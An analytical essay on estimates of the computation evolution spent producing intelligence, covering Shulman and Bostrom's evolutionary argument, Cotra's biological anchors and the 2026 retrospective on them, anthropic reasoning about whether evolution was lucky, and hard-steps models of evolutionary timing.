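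The world has about $10^{19}$ insects. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about $10^5$, there would be $10^{24}$ insect neurons. Shulman and Bostrom multiplied this by ten to cover all other animals, which gives $10^{25}$. People hardly affect the total, because there were fewer than ten million of them before farming, with fewer than $10^{18}$ neurons altogether.

The search has to cover a billion years and finish in one, so the computer has to run a billion times faster than life. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and FLOPS means operations per second. If simulating one neuron at its natural speed takes $c$ FLOPS, the computer needs

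$$10^{25} \times 10^9 \times c = 10^{34}\,c \text{ FLOPS}$$

The value of $c$ depends on how much detail the simulation includes. The last column of the table gives the total computation, which is the speed multiplied by the 32 million seconds in a year.

| Model of a neuron | FLOPS per neuron | FLOPS for a one-year run | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁴² |
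| Very simple neuron | 1,000 | 10³⁷ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Electrically realistic neuron | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Neuron in many separate compartments | 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ | 4 × 10⁵⁰ to 4 × 10⁵¹ |

Shulman and Bostrom gave the range as $10^{31}$ to $10^{44}$ FLOPS. The upper end matches their inputs, but the lower end should be about $10^{34}$. At $10^{31}$ FLOPS, each neuron would perform only one operation every 17 minutes.

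This slip makes Shulman and Bostrom look wrong to conclude that a century of growth in computing power at the existing rate would not close the gap. The fastest computer when they were writing, Japan's K computer, managed $10^{16}$ FLOPS, and ordinary computers had been taking about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. A century at that rate multiplies computing power by about $10^{15}$, which would just reach $10^{31}$ FLOPS. With the corrected figure, their conclusion is right, because the computer would still be a thousand times too slow.

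Thermodynamics provides a check on the upper end. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) applies a thermodynamic approach to a later estimate of the same kind. Photosynthesis captures roughly $10^{14}$ watts, or $3 \times 10^{30}$ joules in a billion years. At Landauer's minimum of $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules per bit, that is enough energy to erase about $10^{51}$ bits. The most detailed simulation needs up to $4 \times 10^{51}$ operations, each involving many bits, and nervous systems used only a small part of life's energy. So the upper end reflects the work of simulating neurons in detail and greatly overstates how much computing the neurons themselves did.

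### What an engineer could leave out

Someone who evolved a mind on purpose could avoid much of evolution's waste. Shulman and Bostrom listed several kinds:

- Evolution was not selecting for intelligence as such. A clever animal can lose out to a duller one that needs less food or matures sooner, and where most animals die young, learning has little time to pay off.
- When selection for intelligence is weak, each improvement spreads slowly, which delays any later improvement that depends on it.
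- Much of selection's effect went into unrelated traits, such as the endless contest between immune systems and parasites.
- Lineages can stay on a local optimum. An engineer could notice this and make the search explore more widely, or set tests that become harder by small steps.
- Mutation keeps producing changes that have always been fatal, and selection does not use the results of one mutation to predict the effects of similar ones.

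The last item is too strong as a general statement, because past selection made useful variation more likely in simulations of gene networks by Watson and others. But the first item could save a very large amount of computation, since an engineer can score every candidate on reasoning alone.

Shulman and Bostrom found no basis for estimating the total saving. They wrote that, for all anyone knew, it could be "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude" (one order of magnitude is a factor of ten). The next table subtracts these savings from the lowest and highest totals.

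| Saving | Lowest total (FLOP) | Highest total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 × 10⁴¹ | 4 × 10⁵¹ |
| 5 orders of magnitude | 3 × 10³⁶ | 4 × 10⁴⁶ |
| 10 orders of magnitude | 3 × 10³¹ | 4 × 10⁴¹ |
| 25 orders of magnitude | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10²⁶ |

The K computer would have needed anywhere from three seconds, assuming the largest saving and the simplest neurons, to about $10^{23}$ years, assuming the smallest saving and the most detailed neurons. That range is too wide to support a forecast date, and Shulman and Bostrom did not offer one.

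### Cotra's anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra (2020) used biological quantities to forecast when transformative AI (TAI) would arrive. TAI roughly means AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, how fast better methods would reduce that amount, and when some project would be able to afford it.

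Nobody knew the amount, so she took several guesses from biology and called them anchors. The largest was the computation in all animal brains from the first neurons to modern humans. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes the calculation. There are about $10^{21}$ nematodes, a group of tiny worms, and Cotra allowed each one 10,000 FLOPS, which gives $10^{25}$ FLOPS altogether. The 7 billion people alive today come to nearly as much at $10^{15}$ FLOPS each, but for most of history there were far fewer of them or none. So she treated the average human ancestor as a creature like a nematode in a population of that size, and multiplied by the time since neurons appeared:

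$$10^{25} \text{ FLOPS} \times 10^{16} \text{ seconds} = 10^{41} \text{ FLOP}$$

This is close to Shulman and Bostrom's lowest total, but the agreement is partly a coincidence. A typical nematode has about 300 neurons, so Cotra counted about a thirtieth as many neurons as they did but allowed about 30 times as much computation for each.

Counting every worm also assumes that each one's brain contributed to the search. In MacKay's model of natural selection with sexual reproduction, doubling the population hardly changes how fast it improves. If real populations behaved like that, most of the $10^{21}$ worms contributed little to the result, and a computer could run the same search with far fewer.

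The lifetime anchor, at the other extreme, was the computation in one human brain from birth to adulthood. At $10^{15}$ FLOPS for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, that is $10^{24}$ FLOP, which is $10^{17}$ times less than the evolution anchor. Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of 10 per cent and the lifetime anchor 5 per cent. She gave a total of 65 per cent to three anchors in between, which were based on the computation needed to train a neural network comparable to the brain. Her combined forecast, as Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) reports it, gave transformative AI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

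Unlike the other anchors, the evolution anchor assumes more computation than almost anyone expects engineers to need. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, treats such figures as soft upper bounds. If a search on evolution's scale would produce a mind, then a project with enough computation to run that search has at least one way to succeed, and it will use a method that needs less if anyone has found one. Cotra also assumed that better methods could reduce the $10^{41}$ FLOP to about $10^{36}$ by 2100. On those assumptions, even this anchor alone implied roughly a 50 per cent chance of transformative AI this century.

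An upper bound has to include all the computation the search needs, but Cotra's figure covers only neurons. Sempere accepts that rerunning evolution would probably produce something as intelligent as people, but objects that the neurons need a world to react to. He estimates that running the video game Minecraft takes about 500 billion FLOPS. Simulating one such world for all the animals to share would add almost nothing to the total, while simulating a separate one for each of $10^{21}$ animals would multiply it by 50 million, to about $5 \times 10^{48}$ FLOP. A physically realistic planet could require far more computation.

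Shulman and Bostrom had considered this problem and were less worried. They doubted that a close copy of nature would be the best place to evolve intelligence, and thought a simpler environment with tests of abstract reasoning might work better and need much less computation. That is plausible, but nobody has evolved general intelligence in a simple environment, so the bound depends on a guess. The bound also assumes that evolution on Earth was not extraordinarily lucky.

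### The 20-watt objection

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejected the whole approach. He wrote it as a series of imaginary conversations with forecasters, including one who around 2006 had counted the operations that evolution used and got about $10^{43}$. (Yudkowsky did not remember the exact figure.)

Yudkowsky's main objection is that two methods can use the same resource in completely different ways. Nobody concludes from the brain's 20 watts that AI will arrive when computers can draw that much power. He thinks comparing numbers of operations is no better, and that it seems better only because people know how differently brains and chips use energy but don't know how brains and future AI systems use computation.

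He thought the date of AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Only the available computing power can be graphed neatly. Evolution provides a single data point on the computing power needed, and it applies to a method that engineers will probably never use.

Yudkowsky also denied that the evolution figure was equally likely to be too high or too low. Researchers rarely forget a good method, so the computation required by the most efficient known way to build a mind can only fall. He says he dismissed the figure in 2006 as absurdly large because he expected something to replace evolutionary search, though he did not foresee that it would be gradient descent.

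Yudkowsky then tested Cotra's assumption that better methods halve the computation needed every two or three years. If that had been true in the past, researchers using only methods from before 2017 could have matched GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with about twice its computation. Researchers with 2006 methods could have built a professional-level Go program with 8 to 16 times the computation of AlphaGo. He found both conclusions unbelievable, and progress in methods turned out to be the weakest part of Cotra's forecast.

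Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) answers that much of this criticism supports treating the evolution figure as an upper bound. If the figure is predictably too high, it is a bad central estimate but may still be a good upper bound. Cotra's report had said that AI might come by an entirely different route, in which case it would probably come sooner.

Karnofsky also thought the comparison with watts was unfair. He would take seriously an estimate based on power if AI improved steadily as it used more power and had begun to match insects at about the power an insect uses. He thought computation had a record somewhat like this. But his central claim was that people "can use computations at least as intelligently as evolution did". This is close to the premise that Shulman and Bostrom said needs support from outside the evolutionary argument, so the ceiling cannot also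 count as evidence for it.

One reader replied that evolution and human research take different paths through the space of possible designs, and that the length of one path is little guide to the length of the other. Karnofsky answered that this difference does not refute the guess that human research needs no more computation than evolution did. His logic is right and the guess is reasonable, but it is harder to say how much anyone learns from an upper limit so far above the computation available to them.

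A ceiling on the training computation needed is informative to a forecaster who is otherwise very uncertain. OpenAI's GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP to train. If a forecaster is sure that the amount needed lies between that and $10^{41}$ FLOP, and spreads their belief evenly over the 17.5 orders of magnitude in between, each order of magnitude gets a probability of about 6 per cent. Raising the ceiling by a factor of $10^{20}$, to $10^{61}$ FLOP, only roughly halves the chance that the next tenfold increase will be enough, to just under 3 per cent. A forecaster who knows anything specific about how AI systems improve should give that knowledge much more weight than the ceiling.

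### The forecast six years later

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), Scott Alexander looked back at Cotra's forecast and thought she had been right about most of the difficult questions. She had expected AI to improve mainly through more computation, and her estimates of how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper were close. Yet her median date in the 2050s already looked about twenty years too late.

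Most of the error came from a number that has nothing to do with biology. Researchers often combine growth in hardware with progress in methods and call the result effective computation. Cotra expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year. According to a 2025 review by John Crox, which used data from the research group Epoch AI, the real figure was 10.7. Hardware and longer training runs alone supplied a factor of 3.6, and better methods supplied another factor of 3, where she had expected about 1.3. Over six years the difference compounds:

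$$3.6^6 \approx 2{,}200, \qquad 10.7^6 \approx 1{,}500{,}000$$

So effective computation by 2026 was about 700 times what she had forecast.

Cotra had based her estimate of how fast methods improve mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved about every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate because she expected progress on transformative AI to be harder, and said she had spent the least time on this part of the model. Later research found that methods improve much faster on difficult tasks, where plenty of improvements remain, than on easy ones. When Crox put the newer figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 update of Cotra's model, the predicted date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

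The evolution anchor had little effect on the forecast, even though the forecast is famous for including it. Alexander found that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancelled out, and that the forecast would have barely changed if it had used only an anchor based on the brain and tasks lasting hours to days. He thought this might be a sign that the averaging worked, but said it may have been luck.

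A reader, David Schneider-Joseph, found a similar weakness in Cotra's guess that machines were about 300 times less efficient than the brain. According to Alexander's *Open Thread 422* (2026), she reached this figure partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph pointed out that these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer twenty years earlier or later, even though machine learning would have been in a completely different state.

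Yudkowsky's record is also mixed. He had said that people would find a faster approach first if the existing one would not pay off until the 2050s, and he was right that the median was too late. But he also suspected that models built like GPT-3 would stop improving at a level not far beyond GPT-3's, and that AI would need quite different methods. Alexander thinks no such break had occurred by early 2026. His critics say one had. Since 2024, models have produced long chains of reasoning before they answer, which improves results without a larger training run. That was a big change, but these models are still large neural networks trained on text by gradient descent.

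### Training runs in 2026

Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4 took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train, and that xAI's Grok 4 took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ in 2025. If the largest runs kept growing 3.6-fold a year, they would have reached about $3 \times 10^{27}$ by late 2026. That last figure is an extrapolation, since developers seldom publish their figures, but a tenfold error would matter little in a comparison with evolution.

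Cotra's anchors refer to training with 2020 methods, so a fair comparison requires converting the 2026 figure to its 2020 equivalent. If methods became three times as efficient each year for six years, a run of $3 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP achieves what would have taken about $2 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP in 2020.

| Quantity | FLOP |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ |
| One human brain to age 32 (Cotra) | 10²⁴ |
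| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Largest runs of late 2026, extrapolated | 3 × 10²⁷ |
| The same runs, converted to 2020 methods | 2 × 10³⁰ |
| All animal brains since the first neurons (Cotra) | 10⁴¹ |
| Evolution in one year's run (Shulman and Bostrom, corrected) | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 4 × 10⁵¹ |

According to Alexander, AI systems in early 2026 could do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours, and were close to doing tasks that take a day. As of late 2026, the best models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Engineers reached this point with about 50 billion times less computation than the evolution anchor, even after the conversion.

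The lifetime anchor was much closer, but too low for the methods of 2022. Google's PaLM, a language model from that year, took about $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train, more than Cotra's figure for a human brain up to adulthood, and it was far less capable than an adult.

Failed runs and smaller experiments add to the computation needed to build a model, but probably only by a factor of ten or a hundred, which barely affects a 50-billion-fold gap. Counting the brain computation of the people who wrote the training text makes a bigger difference. About 100 billion people have ever lived, and at $10^{24}$ FLOP each, their brains performed at most about $10^{35}$ FLOP. Adding all of that to the language model's total still leaves it a million times below Cotra's figure for evolution. Closing the gap would require also counting the evolution of the writers' brains, and the total would then be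 at least as large as evolution's own.

So the record is strong evidence against treating evolution's computation as the amount these abilities require. It is not a test of whether $10^{41}$ FLOP would be enough to evolve a mind from nothing, because language models never attempted that search. Their success at $10^{27}$ FLOP is just as compatible with a true figure of $10^{35}$ or $10^{60}$. They trained on text, so their developers also didn't have to simulate a world.

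People also disagree about whether human-level AI already exists. If it does, the table shows that the evolution anchor overestimated the computation engineers would need by at least ten orders of magnitude. That conclusion doesn't follow if current models still lack an essential ability, such as learning a new job over several months as an employee does. The missing ability might take a further tenfold increase in computation, or evolution might have needed most of its $10^{41}$ operations to find it.

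## Whether evolution was lucky to produce intelligence

Every estimate of evolution's computation covers only Earth, where evolution produced intelligence. If evolution fails to do so on nearly every other planet with life, a computer would probably have to repeat the whole search many times, and evolution's success on Earth would be poor evidence that intelligence is easy to make.

Shulman and Bostrom described two scenarios. In one, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to the human brain, and most planets with life produce human-level intelligence. In the other, workable designs are rare and no smooth path leads to them, so only 1 in $10^{1000}$ planets with life produces such intelligence. In either scenario, observers will find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, because planets where it didn't evolve have no observers. The resulting bias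 is called an observation selection effect.

When an ability has evolved, that is usually evidence that it was not extraordinarily hard to evolve. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, uses the example of sonar. If sonar were extraordinarily hard to evolve, people would probably live on a planet without it, so the existence of bats is good evidence that sonar is easier to evolve than that. This reasoning fails for intelligence, because people could only find themselves on a planet where intelligence had evolved, however hard that was.

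### The coin toss

Philosophers disagree about what people can infer from their own existence. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main positions with a story in which God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, God creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. One of these people knows all this and finds that her room number is 10 or lower. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

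Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), she should reason as if she were a random sample from all the observers in her reference class, the group she could have turned out to belong to. Before she sees her number, heads and tails are equally likely. A low number is certain after heads but has a chance of only 10 in 1,000 after tails, so

$$P(\text{heads} \mid \text{low number}) = \frac{\tfrac12 \times 1}{\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac{1}{100}} = \frac{100}{101}$$

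Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), her existence is also evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Tails creates a hundred times as many people, so before she sees her number she should think tails a hundred times as likely as heads. The low number then favours heads by the same factor, so she should end up thinking heads and tails equally likely.

| Assumption | Chance of heads before seeing the number | Chance of heads after seeing a low number |
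|---|---|---|
| SSA alone | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SSA with SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

Suppose the reference class is all evolved intelligent beings. They all come from planets where intelligence evolved, whether that was easy or hard, so under SSA alone our existence favours neither scenario. Under SIA, our existence favours easy evolution by a factor of about $10^{1000}$, because easy evolution produces that many times more planets with observers like us. If biologists found evidence favouring hard evolution by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepts SIA would still favour easy evolution by $10^{976}$ to 1.

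Shulman gives an example that makes SIA seem natural. A radio station tosses a coin and phones one listener if it lands heads and a hundred if it lands tails. A listener who gets a call should suspect tails. But the listeners who get no call still exist, whereas people who are never born do not. *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, by Ćirković, examines several arguments for SIA and finds them flawed or inconclusive.

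Many people object that SIA settles a question about biology with almost no biological evidence. It also has the odd consequence that anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a world with infinitely many observers like us has to become certain that we live in one. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) show in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* that, under a related rule, a woman who has spent her whole life in a prison cell could become 99.9 per cent sure, from her existence alone, that life arises on more than one in a thousand suitable planets.

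They propose a more modest rule. If there are $N$ suitable planets and each has a chance $p$ of producing observers, the probability that any observers exist is

$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

and this is all that a person's existence bears on. With a million planets, observers are practically certain to exist if $p$ is 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000, so existing does not help anyone tell these apart. If $p$ is 1 in a billion, the probability drops to 0.1 per cent, and existing is strong evidence against it.

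By this rule, Shulman and Bostrom's hard scenario is believable only if the universe has about $10^{1000}$ planets. The observable universe has far fewer than $10^{30}$, though nobody knows how much lies beyond it. But a chance of 1 in $10^{15}$ per planet would require far fewer planets and would weaken the evolutionary argument almost as much.

### Intelligence in other animals

Someone who rejects the self-indication assumption (SIA) has to look at the details of evolutionary history. The selection effect guarantees that everything human intelligence needed evolved at least once among human ancestors, but not that any of it evolved elsewhere, so the animals that impressed Moravec in 1976 are useful evidence.

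Octopuses and people last shared an ancestor at least 560 million years ago, according to Shulman and Bostrom. It was a tiny worm-like animal with a very primitive nervous system. People last shared an ancestor with crows about 300 million years ago, and with elephants about 100 million years ago. All these animals can learn complicated things, and all use tools. Without any training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

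Octopuses and their relatives are the most distant case. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* describes them as mostly solitary, short-lived animals that can still navigate, solve problems and sometimes play. *Time in mind* reports that cuttlefish can remember where and under what conditions they learned something, although they have no hippocampus, the part of the brain mammals use for such memories. Their learning circuits are arranged very differently from a mammal's, according to *Cephalopod Behavior*. So at least two different kinds of brain can support complex learning.

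*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls this evidence unbiased, but that is true only for what evolved after the lineages separated, because they all inherited whatever their common ancestor had. Eyes, for example, evolved many times, but they all rely on opsins, light-sensitive proteins the common ancestor already had. That worm-like ancestor may also have had some obscure feature that later made large brains possible, and evolving it may have taken extraordinary luck.

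Shulman and Bostrom worried about the nervous system, which they thought had evolved only once. That now looks doubtful, since *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* reports that comb jellies, which resemble jellyfish, probably evolved one independently. But their nervous system is a simple net, and biologists disagree about whether brains arose more than once. The same review suggests that a centralized nervous system first appeared in the common ancestor of people and octopuses, but *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary* cites evidence that central nervous systems evolved separately in the two lines. If they did, the octopus is much stronger evidence that brains are easy to evolve.

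These animals also all evolved on Earth, which may be an unusually good place for brains in general. The asteroid impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs may have allowed both large-brained birds and large-brained mammals to evolve.

The largest gap in the evidence is that no other living species has reached human-level intelligence. Octopus or crow intelligence may not lead any further, just as chess programs beat people at chess without being a step towards general intelligence. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* criticizes the common idea that the mammal's neocortex and its counterparts in birds and octopuses are all general-purpose computers that differ mainly in power. But the absence of another species at human level is weak evidence that the last step was hard, because the first species to take it may prevent others from following. People have occupied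 the niche for tool-users, while every other human species has died out.

So other animals are evidence against the idea that complex learning was a fluke once nervous systems existed. This evidence doesn't show whether the ancestral nervous system was a fluke, or whether the step from ape to human intelligence was.

### Hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter used the age of the Earth to argue that intelligence is rare. People appeared roughly halfway through the Sun's ten-billion-year main lifetime. Carter saw no reason why the average time intelligence takes to evolve should be close to the lifetime of a star, so a match would be a coincidence. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, people should have appeared when the Earth was young. Carter therefore concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a planet has, and that observers exist only on the few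 planets where it evolved in time.

He supposed that evolution had to pass through a few hard steps, each of which would normally take longer than the planet stays habitable. Let step $i$ have a small, constant chance $\lambda_i$ of happening per billion years, and let $n$ such steps happen in order. The chance of completing them all by time $t$ is then about

$$\frac{\lambda_1 \lambda_2 \cdots \lambda_n \, t^n}{n!}$$

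Dividing this by the chance of finishing within the habitable period $T$ gives $(t/T)^n$. The $\lambda$s cancel, so the date when intelligence appeared is evidence about the number of hard steps but not about how hard they were.

Robin Hanson illustrated this with a burglar who has one hour to pick five locks. If we hear only about burglars who succeed, a lock that normally takes a million years will have opened in 15 or 20 minutes, and so will one that normally takes ten hours.

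If intelligence requires $n$ hard steps, it appears on average after a fraction $n/(n+1)$ of the habitable period, so $n$ is roughly the time taken divided by the time left. Carter at first allowed for only one or two hard steps. Later estimates gave complex life on land only about another billion years, and with 4.4 billion years already past, that suggests four or five steps. Carter raised his figure in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024) then calculated in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* that land plants could survive for up to another 1.86 billion years, which lowers the estimate to about 2.4.

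The formula also gives the chance that a successful planet would finish at least as early as Earth did.

| Hard steps | With 1.1 billion years left | With 1.86 billion years left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 70% |
| 3 | 51% | 35% |
| 7 | 21% | 8% |
| 20 | 1% | 0.1% |

A history with dozens of hard steps is therefore very unlikely. But as Graham and colleagues point out, one hard step can be improbable enough to make intelligence extremely rare.

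In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021), Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues applied similar reasoning to the dates of several major transitions. They concluded that the expected waiting times probably exceed the Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. This result depends heavily on the prior. The dates are evidence against very short waits, but they barely help distinguish a wait of ten Earth lifetimes from one of a trillion, so a prior spread over an enormous range will still leave much of the probability on enormous waits.

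The early origin of life is weak evidence in the other direction. Brewer and colleagues take life to have begun about half a billion years after the Earth formed. In a simple model where life could have begun at any time in ten billion years, a start at that date is only about seven times more likely if the typical wait is half a billion years than if it is almost endless.

The timing is more useful for locating hard steps. Suppose that there were five and that the last was the appearance of human intelligence. The other four should be scattered at random over the previous 4.4 billion years. The chance that any of them falls in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees is

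$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{6}{4400}\right)^4 \approx 0.5\%$$

The figure is about 44 per cent for the roughly 600 million years since the first brains. Human evolution since that split therefore probably contains no more than one hard step, but the whole evolution of brains could easily contain two.

### Waiting for oxygen

In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024; final version in *Science Advances*, February 2025), Mills, Macalady and colleagues argue that there may have been no hard steps. They examine the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. People usually call these steps improbable because each seems to have happened only once.

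Mills and colleagues give several other reasons why an event might look unique. Earlier or later cases may have died out without a trace. Plants and algae got their photosynthetic parts when an ancestor absorbed a bacterium more than a billion years ago, and biologists long thought this had happened only once, until they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same thing about 100 million years ago. Only three such species are known, and if they had died out a billion years earlier, we would not know about them. The first success can also prevent a second. Early life eventually filled the air with oxygen, which destroyed the conditions in which life had begun.

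Oxygen may also explain why humans evolved when they did. People can live permanently only where the air has at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen, and the atmosphere has reliably had that much for only about the last 400 million years. For about 91 per cent of the Earth's history, people could not have breathed the air, which counts against Carter's assumption that nothing in particular had delayed our arrival.

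If the period when people could have existed began 400 million years ago and will last another 1 to 1.86 billion years, people appeared between 18 and 29 per cent of the way through it. That timing needs no explanation, but it also fits a single hard step during the period, because one hard step, however improbable, is equally likely to happen at any point in it. Mills and colleagues have therefore weakened the evidence for hard steps without showing that there were none, and they do not claim to have falsified Carter's model.

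In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson granted that any one of the known steps might have had to wait for the right environment. But he replied that the steps are spaced fairly evenly, with gaps about as long as the time the Earth has left. He would expect this pattern if the steps were hard, but considers it a remarkable coincidence if they were only waiting for the right environment. He also pointed to the lack of visible alien civilizations, which he thinks appear only about once per million galaxies.

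The coincidence is less remarkable than Hanson suggests. The five steps are on average 0.84 billion years apart, but the longest gaps are two to three times the shortest, and some researchers had already used even spacing as a test for choosing the steps. The absence of visible aliens is a better argument that something is improbable, but that may be travel between stars, which has no bearing on how hard intelligence is to evolve. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) cites the reassessment as having blunted the impact of Hanson's own model of how aliens spread.

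### What luck would mean for engineers

Whether evolution was lucky to produce intelligence matters a great deal to anyone who hopes to rerun evolution on a computer. It matters much less to engineers who can learn from the intelligence that already exists. They are like someone who has watched the owner open a safe and can now open it easily, though guessing among its trillion combinations would almost certainly fail.

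Engineers can study intelligence that already exists, but how much this helps them depends on which step in its evolution was lucky. Shulman points out that early hard steps matter less for AI. If the lucky event was the origin of life or of complex cells, engineers can ignore it because they already have computers. If it was some feature of the first nervous systems, they can study that feature in living animals, though they may not recognize it. If it was the last step to human intelligence, they can study billions of human brains and an enormous amount of human writing.

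Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, suggest that there were two great obstacles to the evolution of intelligence like ours, the genetic code and symbolic language. A code and its reader are useless without each other, so they have to arise together. Similarly, the first people to use a word with a new meaning gained nothing unless somebody else understood it. This is still a conjecture, but if it is right, intelligence like ours would be very rare. These obstacles would hardly affect a company that trains a language model, because the text it uses comes from people who already had a language.

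Human records help less with abilities that leave little trace in them, which may include the emotional sense of progress that Sutskever described. If evolution needed luck to produce such an ability, engineers would have to learn how the brain does it or discover another way.

The success of language models is not subject to the observation selection effect, because people would exist whether or not the models worked. That makes it better evidence about what engineers can build than anything in the history of octopuses or oxygen. But the models were trained on human text, so their success does not show how often evolution produces a species that can write.
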